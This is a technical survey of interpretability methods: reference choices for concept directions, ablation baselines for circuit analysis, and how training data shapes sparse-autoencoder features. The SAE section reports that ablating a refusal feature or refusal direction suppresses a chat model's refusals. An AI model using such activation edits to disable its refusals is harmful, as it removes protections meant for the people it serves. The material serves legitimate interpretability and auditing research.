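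Classification accuracy is a poor guide to whether a concept direction would stay much the same if it were computed from different examples. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions from short stories about a concept and its opposite. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random story about the concept scores above a random story about the opposite, where 0.5 is chance. With 8 stories on each side, the median AUC was already 0.81 to 0.93 across three models. Yet two directions computed from separate draws of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, or more than 60 degrees apart. With 128 stories, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Many different directions can separate the same two groups, so steering a model with a direction, or comparing it with other directions, requires more data than classification alone.

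### Why a TCAV score can stay noisy

The TCAV score may still vary between runs even when the concept vector is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run may give 0.7 and another 0.5, which would lead to different conclusions about the same concept and model.

This happens because TCAV counts only the sign of each picture's sensitivity. For large N, a picture's sensitivity across runs is roughly normally distributed around its limiting value, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of three invented pictures counts as positive, assuming a standard deviation of exactly 1/√N.

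| Limiting sensitivity | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 84 | 99.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A picture with a limiting sensitivity of zero is equally likely to get a positive or negative sensitivity at every N. Increasing N narrows the distribution but leaves half of it on each side of zero. Wenkmann and Garreau call pictures on or near this threshold "borderline points". Each run uses the same vector for every picture, so borderline pictures can flip together, and testing more zebra pictures doesn't average the flips away.

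Strictly, the variance persists as N grows only when the sensitivity is exactly zero, so the plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau see up to N = 300 may be partly slow convergence. The plateaus also vary greatly in size. The fitted curve for ResNet-50 with logistic regression levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. The figure is 0.15 for one layer of a text classifier. It is 0.27 for one concept in a small income-prediction model with the hinge loss, which is enough to make a score of 0.7 indistinguishable from 0.5.

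The standard remedy is to average the scores of several runs, each with its own references. With a budget of R references split into s runs of N = R/s, and a single-run variance of a/N + b, the average has variance

(a/N + b) / s = a/R + b/s

The first term depends only on the total number of references, while the second shrinks with every extra run. With the fitted values for ResNet-50 (a = 0.0396, b = 0.00134), a single run with 2,000 references has a variance of 0.00136. Splitting the same references into twenty runs of 100 reduces the variance to about a sixteenth of that.

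Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score. To get a stable vector for steering a model or correcting a bias, they recommend using the difference of means in one run, with as many references as the budget allows. The difference of means is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, according to earlier work they cite.

Runs can also be too small. In the table above, the picture with a limiting sensitivity of 0.1 counts as positive in only 62 percent of runs at N = 10. Averaging hundreds of such runs would give a stable score too close to 0.5.

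### Opposite, absence or neutral text

No amount of sampling can tell the researcher which kind of text to use as the reference.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, distinguish two contrasts for a concept such as positive sentiment. A *bipolar* contrast compares "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful". A *unipolar* contrast compares it with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses no sentiment:

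bipolar: v = μ₊ − μ₋

unipolar: v = μ₊ − μ₀

In an invented model that represents each text with two numbers, how favourable it is and how opinionated it is, the averages might be (2, 1) for praise, (−2, 1) for criticism and (0, 0) for plain facts. Subtracting the criticism average from the praise average gives the bipolar direction, (4, 0), which measures only favour. Subtracting the plain-facts average instead gives the unipolar direction, (2, 1), which is about 27 degrees away and also measures how opinionated the text is.

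Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in five language models, for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. They moved activations the same distance along each kind of direction and recorded how much a classifier's score for the positive pole rose. The average rise was 0.294 standardized units with bipolar directions and 0.055 with unipolar ones. This test favours bipolar directions, because the classifier distinguished between the two poles. A classifier that detected whether a text expressed any sentiment at all might well have shown a larger rise with unipolar directions.

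A concept can have more than one opposite, so using an opposite pole also requires choosing which one. Suppose a model represents emotions by pleasantness and arousal, with calm at (1, −1), anxious and angry at (−1, 1), excited and joyful at (1, 1), and sad at (−1, −1).

| Reference for "calm" | Direction | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | (2, −2) | both equally |
| Excited | (0, −2) | low arousal |
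| Sad | (2, 0) | pleasantness |
| Average of anxious, angry and sad | (2, −1.33) | pleasantness |
| Average of excited, joyful and sad | (0.67, −1.33) | low arousal |

The direction for calm against "excited" is at right angles to the direction for calm against "sad". A researcher could call either one the calm direction, and neither contains any sampling error.

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that defining a direction takes a pair of contrasting concepts, not just one concept's name. They built 1,036 pairs, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task). Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of a pair. Each story shares its setup and characters with a counterpart on the other side, so subtracting one side from the other cancels most of what is unrelated to the concept. They criticize earlier work that measured each emotion against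 the average of many others. They argue that a "calm" vector built against mostly negative emotions largely follows the axis from pleasant to unpleasant and shifts when the set of emotions changes. They give no measurements for this, but the last two rows of the table show how it can happen.

Image researchers can make the same kind of comparison with a relative TCAV score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes this score, which uses images of another specific concept as references instead of random images. For example, a researcher could test stripes against dots.

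Even with a matched pair, it's unclear what counts as a high score, because text about neither pole may not score zero. When Scherbakov and colleagues compare several concepts at once, they usually standardize the scores against another reference set, chosen separately for each analysis. For coding agents, they plot changes in each concept relative to the episode's own baseline. A concept that stayed strongly active throughout the episode would look flat in such a plot.

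### Subtracting the mean over all concepts

Many concepts, such as "Jupiter", have no natural opposite to serve as a reference. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) addresses this with *mean-centering*. A language model's activations are scattered around a point offset from zero in a consistent direction, and mean-centering subtracts that offset. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) treat an activation as the sum of a component shared by all words and one specific to the word. They estimate the shared component by averaging over 100 varied words, from "gondola" to "knowledge", and subtract it from the activation for "Jupiter". Without this step, they explain, the shared component dominates every cosine between activations.

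A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose three mathematical concepts have the average activations (10, 1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1). They share the 10 in the first coordinate, and each has a 1 in a different coordinate. We can compute the concepts' directions against four different references.

| Reference | Direction for the first concept | Cosine between any two concepts |
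|---|---|---|
| Zero | (10, 1, 0, 0) | 0.99 |
| Cookery texts at (2, 0, 0, 0) | (8, 1, 0, 0) | 0.98 |
| General mathematics at (9, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Mean of the three concepts | (0, 0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | −0.50 |

Measured from zero, two concepts have a dot product of 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 100/101. Centering removes the shared component of 10, which leaves a dot product of −1/3 and squared lengths of 2/3, so the cosine becomes −0.5. Depending on the reference, the same three concepts look nearly identical, moderately related or opposed.

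The negative value is not evidence that the concepts are opposed, because centered vectors always add up to zero. If n of them have equal lengths, their average cosine must be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts and −0.007 for 136.

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) compared such constructions for 136 real mathematical concepts. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff recorded the activations of four other models at the last token of each text. He tested the vectors by their separation AUC, which is how often a text about a vector's concept scored higher on that vector than a text about another concept. With a single baseline corpus, the average cosine between concept vectors was 0.68 to 0.84 across the models, and the AUC was 0.58 to 0.67. Centering lowered the average cosine to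 0.00 and raised the AUC to 0.73–0.77.

Here are the results for one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The last two columns show how texts about a specific structure, such as a field, score on a more general structure that includes it, such as a ring, and on an unrelated structure. A value of 1 means that they score as high as texts about that structure itself.

| Construction | Mean cosine | Separation AUC | Score on the general structure | Score on an unrelated structure |
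|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Minus general mathematics | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Minus general mathematics, "mathematics" direction removed | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Minus general mathematics, ten main directions of variation removed | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Centered | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

With a single baseline, texts about fields score almost as high on an unrelated structure as on rings, because the vector mostly measures how mathematical a text is and all the texts compared are mathematical. After centering, their score on the unrelated structure falls to about zero.

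The drop in cosine to 0.00 follows from the arithmetic, as Gangloff notes, so the separation AUC is more informative. Removing the ten main directions of variation left the cosine at 0.78 but achieved almost the same separation as centering. Two concept vectors can therefore have a high cosine and still distinguish their concepts.

In this study, the choice of which tokens to read mattered more than the choice of reference. Averaging the activations over all tokens of a text, instead of using only the last one, raised the separation AUC to between 0.95 and 0.97. Simple word statistics of the texts reached 0.98 without any model activations, so good separation doesn't show that a vector captures more than vocabulary.

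### What centering discards

The component that centering removes can be a real feature of the model. Gangloff applied a Jacobian lens to the shared part of his single-baseline vectors and found words such as "therefore", "thus" and "hence". When he steered a model strongly with these vectors, 94 percent of the words it wrote were such connectives. The shared part seems to represent the style of a mathematical derivation. It makes rings harder to distinguish from fields, but it would help distinguish a proof from a recipe.

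In the toy example, a cookery text at (2, 0, 0, 0) and a general mathematics text at (9, 0, 0, 0) both score exactly zero on all three centered directions, so no combination of those directions can detect mathematics. The same could happen to an auditor who centers directions for lying, bluffing and misleading by omission. Centering removes whatever the three have in common, which may be the deception she was looking for. Adding politeness, curiosity and boredom to the set restores part of what they share. A centered direction therefore depends on the whole list of concepts, and anyone who wants to reproduce it needs that list.

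A single baseline is the right choice for detecting whether a concept is present at all. For example, a monitor that has to pick out mathematical texts from everyday conversations should use everyday conversations as its reference. A single baseline is also the practical choice for a researcher with only one concept, because centering requires a set of concepts to average over. Centering is better for deciding which of several related concepts a text is about. For a question with two definite sides, such as honest or dishonest, matched opposites are better still, because they also cancel out the topic and characters that the paired examples share.

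A concept direction can be computed with more than one reference. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses two to compute directions for words printed on pictures. It first subtracts the activation for the same picture with scrambled lettering, which controls for the background and the way the word is drawn. It then subtracts the average over a vocabulary of about 1,500 words and names and 80 invented words, which removes what all printed words share.

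Gangloff also tried a reference designed for the narrower question of whether an object is an instance of a structure (the integers, for example, are an abelian group). When he read his centered concept vectors at the object's name in yes-or-no questions, they did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.52. He then computed directions from such questions, using objects that are not instances of the structure as the reference, and the AUC rose to 0.82 to 0.89. Because he changed the texts and the token position along with the reference, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reference. To find out, he proposes building vectors with every combination of the three choices.

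## Choosing the baseline for ablation and attribution

Ablation results depend on the value a researcher substitutes for a component's output, much as concept directions depend on the examples a researcher subtracts. The researcher has to supply a substitute because later layers still need an input from that component.

### What to put in the component's place

Write a(x) for the component's output on prompt x. These are the common substitutes:

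| Ablation | Substitute for a(x) | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component adds, including what it adds on every prompt |
| Mean | The average of a over a dataset | How this prompt's output differs from the dataset's average |
| Resample | a(x′), the output on another prompt x′ | What depends on the differences between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage over a dataset | What the model loses without prompt-specific information from the component |

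Suppose a component adds 6 to the logit of "good" on positive prompts and 4 on negative ones. On a positive prompt, the substitutes have these effects:

| Substitute | Value | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean over a balanced set | 5 | 1 |
| Mean over positive prompts | 6 | 0 |
| Output on a matching negative prompt | 4 | 2 |

The 6 is evidence that the component contributes heavily to this logit, but not that it deals with sentiment, because a component that added 6 to the logit on every prompt would get the same result. The 1 is evidence about sentiment, since it shows that the component raises the logit by 1 more on positive prompts than it does on average. The 0 shows only that the component doesn't distinguish one positive prompt from another, which doesn't make it irrelevant to sentiment.

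Even when the averaging set contains both kinds of prompt, their proportions affect how much the ablation removes. If a share p of the set is positive, the mean is 4 + 2p and the ablation removes 2 − 2p. With 90 percent positive prompts, it removes only 0.2.

### Damage from the substitute itself

The balanced mean of 5 is a value that this component never produces, so the later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about the component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion*, the only kind that measures the component's importance, removes information about the prompt that the later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

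Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible. It uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x of L( M(x, a), M(x) )

where M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. No substitute chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random substitute amounts to a mixture of constants, and each of them does at least as much damage as the best one. Any extra damage under zero, mean or random resample ablation therefore comes from spoofing.

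Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated MLPs and attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage seen with the older methods.

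But the optimal constant can also replace part of what the component contributes. On a dataset of only positive prompts, the optimal constant for the invented component is 6, so the measured effect is zero even though the component adds 6 every time. Optimal ablation removes the arbitrary choice of value, but the researcher still has to choose the dataset.

The way researchers corrupt a prompt can also change which layers appear important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, restore one component's activation from the clean prompt and measure how far this recovers the correct answer. They corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the key tokens or by swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".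 On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, in the region where earlier work had located factual recall, while with swaps the peak barely stood out. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Attention patterns in the IOI task suggest a cause. Certain heads copy a name to the output, and on clean prompts they gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise they gave it 0.26 and the other name 0.21, so the noise seems to have disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, though they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

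Researchers who swap tokens must still choose which ones to change, and the choice can affect which heads they find. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name-copying heads when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the other two names. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes a similar case involving the IOI circuit's four induction heads, which help detect that a name is repeated. One of these heads ranks second in importance when the corrupted prompt uses random names throughout, but all four fall outside the top 26 when it uses a swap. This is probably because swapping one name for the other still leaves a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition does much the same on both prompts.

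### One circuit with many scores

Researchers also use ablation to test whole circuits. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit gap of the circuit) / (logit gap of the full model)

For IOI, the gap is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. "Interpretability in the Wild", which introduced the IOI circuit, reported a faithfulness of 87 percent using mean ablation on whole components and distinguishing between token positions.

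Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied those choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave higher scores, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. This fits the lower scores from resampling, because a mean over one prompt is a resample, and adding prompts moves it closer to the full mean.

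Miller and colleagues show that different ablation methods can define different circuits, rather than measure the same circuit more or less accurately. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one of the transformer's connections only for information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count under resample ablation, which leaves the information intact because the positions are the same in every prompt. Three automatic search methods based on resampling perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resample ablation but failed to fully recover the one defined by zero ablation.

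Since the program is known exactly, the disagreement can't come from noise or a poor search. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", and this example strongly supports that. In IOI, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that determines that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation over similar sentences holds that fixed and tests only the choice between names.

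### Which findings survive a change of ablation

More recent studies have repeated their main experiments with another ablation method, with mixed results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) removed circuits for six tasks from five models. Its conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a circuit for completing Python documentation in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was found with resampling but scored 0.00 under mean ablation. The corresponding circuit in a 1-billion-parameter Llama, at the same size setting, scored 0.92.

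The studies differ in how much of the network they replaced. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and kept the rest, whereas *Circuit Condensation* kept a small circuit and replaced everything else. That paper suggests that sensitivity to the substitute grows with the number of ablated connections.

Control conditions can be more sensitive than the main result. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, selected the 1 percent of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena and ablated them in seven models. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percent:

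| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The drop from ablating the selected units hardly changed, but the evidence that these units are special became much weaker. For five of the models, the drops under zero ablation and mean ablation had correlations of at least 0.988. Those models have mean activations close to zero, so replacing an activation with the mean is nearly the same as replacing it with zero. The correlation was only 0.541 for GPT-2, where the mean is often far from zero.

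Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used the ablation type to check a suspicious result. They extracted circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using tokens from different frequency bands, such as rare or common ones. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one band. The researchers added these to a core shared by all the circuits and measured how much more they improved accuracy on their own band than on the others:

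| Pythia model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| 1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| 1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampling procedure. The evidence for this is less clear than it appears, because in the three largest models the advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resampling, but too variable to be significant. Under zero ablation, those models' accuracy was too close to zero to compare. The best evidence for the attribution is that the 160M model still benefited from the added connections under zero ablation, but by the same amount on all bands.

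Sometimes a better experimental design matters more than a better substitute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were already ablated gave an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four substitutes tested. A backup does little while the main head works, so ablating it alone would have little effect with any substitute.

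### Baselines for crediting inputs

Attribution methods divide a model's score among the parts of its input, and they need a baseline for the same reason. *Integrated gradients* moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to the real input x and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

credit of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x

The features' credits add up to f(x) − f(b), the model's output on the input x minus its output on the baseline b. For example, if a model multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, its output on the input (3, 2) is 6. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets a credit of 3. With the baseline (3, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 6. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero credit. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even if a classifier recognizes zebras by their black stripes.

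Circuit researchers apply the same idea to model components. Li and Subramani use a version that averages gradients along the line from a corrupted prompt to the real one, which makes the corrupted prompt the baseline. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested different baselines in a simpler version that uses a single gradient. The IOI scores measure how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the method recovered the known circuit of a specially trained model, so higher is better.

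| Baseline activation | IOI in GPT-2 | IOI in Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual prompts look far better than the other baselines on GPT-2, but the benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to score the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way. Counterfactual prompts did slightly worse than the other baselines when the results were compared with the known circuit.

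*SHAP*, another widely used attribution method, takes its baseline from a set of background data. It fills in missing features from the background examples, adds the real features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For a linear model in which feature i has weight wᵢ, this simplifies to

credit of feature i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the background data)

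which has the same form as mean ablation. Suppose a credit score rises by one point per $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $60,000. If the background consists of all applicants, who earn $40,000 on average, income gets a credit of +20. If it consists of approved applicants, who average $75,000, income gets −15. Both are correct. Income raises this person's score above the average applicant's and lowers it below that of the average approved applicant. An explanation that lists income as a "positive factor" without naming the background data leaves out half of the comparison.

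### Effects that cancel in an average

Researchers usually report an average effect over a dataset. Even with a suitable baseline, opposite effects can cancel in that average, as they did for "great" in sincere and sarcastic text. In the sentiment example, mean ablation over a balanced set lowers the logit by 1 on every positive prompt and raises it by 1 on every negative prompt, so the average effect is zero.

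A clearly positive average can mislead too. If an intervention raises a score by 1 on 80 prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 20, the average change is +0.4. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports two cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for IOI as a whole, but it was active only on prompts with the names in BABA order, not ABBA. In the second, adding a vector to a model's activations smoothly increased the average probability of the intended answer but lowered that probability on a significant fraction of examples.

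Other work on IOI also finds differences between prompt formats. Miller and colleagues measured higher faithfulness on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by format. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found on one variant of a task and tests them on held-out prompts from another. The circuits often failed, and for some pairs of variants neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant.

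A circuit's faithfulness score can also depend on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Dividing the average gaps gives a faithfulness of 80 percent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 300, gives 188 percent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead substantially raised the IOI circuit's score, and that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

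Reporting the spread of effects and the results for each subgroup would expose many of these problems. But a researcher who keeps splitting the data will eventually find a difference by chance, and two circuits can have different connections without working differently. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search on the same frequency band of the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits performed equally well on each other's test data. A difference between ABBA and BABA circuits therefore means little until the researcher has compared it with the differences between repeated runs on one format and tested each circuit on the other format.

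## Choosing the data that trains and labels a sparse autoencoder

Unlike attention heads and MLPs, which are already part of the model, a sparse autoencoder's features exist only after researchers train it on text. The researchers then use text again to work out what each feature means. The choice of text at either step can change what they report about the model, even if the model stays the same.

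### What the training loss rewards

For an activation h, a standard SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zeros, so each entry of z is zero or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature and has length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes the average, over all activations from the corpus, of

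loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most entries at zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries.

Because the loss is an average, a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a pattern adds a vector of length a to a share p of the activations, at right angles to everything else. Without a feature for it, the average error is pa². With one, the best value for its entry is a − α/2, and the loss falls by

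saving = p(a − α/2)²

If two patterns are equally strong but one occurs a thousand times as often, learning a feature for the more common one reduces the total training loss a thousand times as much. A sparse autoencoder with a limited number of features will therefore tend to learn common patterns. Changing the corpus changes how often each pattern occurs, so it can change which features the autoencoder learns even though the model is the same.

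In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns, some far more frequent than others. They gave each design the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. Each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the patterns and the other three found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every pattern was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent and the other three still found almost none, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

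The loss also depends on which patterns occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two patterns always co-occur in the training activations, reconstruction alone cannot separate them. Merging them into one feature also lowers the activity penalty. For two perpendicular patterns of length 1, separate features have a total activity of 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs both with an activity of about 1.41.

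Some patterns occur only when a broader one does, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog". Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary must split such a pair into mutually exclusive features, such as labradors and other dogs, rather than keep a separate feature for each pattern. The absence of a general "dog" feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

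An SAE that may use too few features at once can mix partially correlated patterns into the same feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 50 patterns, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five features at a time. It mixed correlated patterns and reached an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true patterns under the same limit. Training to reduce error therefore moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary here, and the mixtures it learns depend on the correlations in the corpus.

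### A refusal feature that web text did not produce

The training corpus can determine whether an SAE has a feature that matters for safety. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

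The researchers then looked for the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The chat-trained SAE had a feature that fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. Removing that feature's direction from the model suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest feature in the web-trained SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and removing it suppressed refusals less effectively. Even 32 features from the web-trained SAE approximated the refusal direction less accurately than one from the chat-trained SAE.

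They attribute this to frequency. Web text often mentions harm but seldom contains a harmful instruction to an assistant. Suppose one token in a thousand ends such an instruction in chats, compared with one in a million on the web. Ignoring the activity penalty, the pattern would have to be about 32 times as strong in web text for a feature to reduce squared reconstruction error by as much.

This problem shows up only slightly in general quality scores. On chat text, the web-trained SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and the chat-trained one 81 percent. The training corpus also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the activations of the base model (the version before chat training) on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

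The evidence comes from one small model with one SAE per corpus, so it doesn't show how much results vary when training is repeated on the same text. Some of the difference between the best single features could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the difference in how well the whole dictionaries rebuilt the direction. An auditor who finds no refusal feature in a web-trained SAE should at least train another on chats before reporting that the model has none.

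### How much text is enough

How much data an SAE needs depends on whether a researcher wants one that works well or one whose individual features can be found again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. At 25 million, the SAEs' rebuilt activations preserved the language model's predictions about as well as the reference's did, and at 5 million they did modestly worse. Other scores, which depend partly on a benchmark's own list of concepts, often rose and fell with no clear trend as the data increased.

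The results were different for recovery of the same features. Ghosh and colleagues matched each feature to a partner in the reference SAE, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. The table gives the percentage of features for which both matches gave the same partner, and the percentage that also had cosine similarities of at least 0.7 in both matches. The model is Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit on active features across a batch of activations.

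| Activations | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, close match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76 | 28 | 67 | 2 |
| 25 million | 83 | 41 | 80 | 17 |
| 50 million | 85 | 47 | 83 | 29 |

A shared feature's partner can be a poor match. In one pair with moderate alignment, the 5-million feature responded to medical terms and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The percentages may also overstate how well the small budgets do, because the two SAEs may have started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

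The choice of activations used to train the SAE also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations as far apart as possible. A language model could describe the features from the spread-out selection more accurately in 79 percent of comparisons, but random selection better preserved the studied model's predictions. Spreading out the selection favours unusually long activation vectors. With 5 million activations, their average length was 29 percent above that of the full stream, so the SAE's training data did not represent the full stream.

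Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE *identifiable* if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary. Ordinary SAEs don't seem to be identifiable.

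### Same text, different features

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. By the strict criterion in the table above, the two shared 42 percent of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, on average about 35 percent of each SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

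Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Any single SAE therefore probably misses features that people could have understood. The features that fired least often were the least likely to reappear, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare behaviour.

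In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with 96 seeds. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and as unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the criterion is looser. It compares only decoder vectors and lets several features match the same one.

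More text reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE made a larger difference. An SAE with a ReLU and an activity penalty had only 0.3 percent unstable features and 81 percent stable ones, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE.

Unstable features can still describe something that every run finds. If activations are spread evenly in all directions across a plane, one SAE might learn three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane using positive amounts of at most two features, and by symmetry both have the same loss. But each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none match. Both SAEs recover the same plane, but the way they divide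 it into features is arbitrary.

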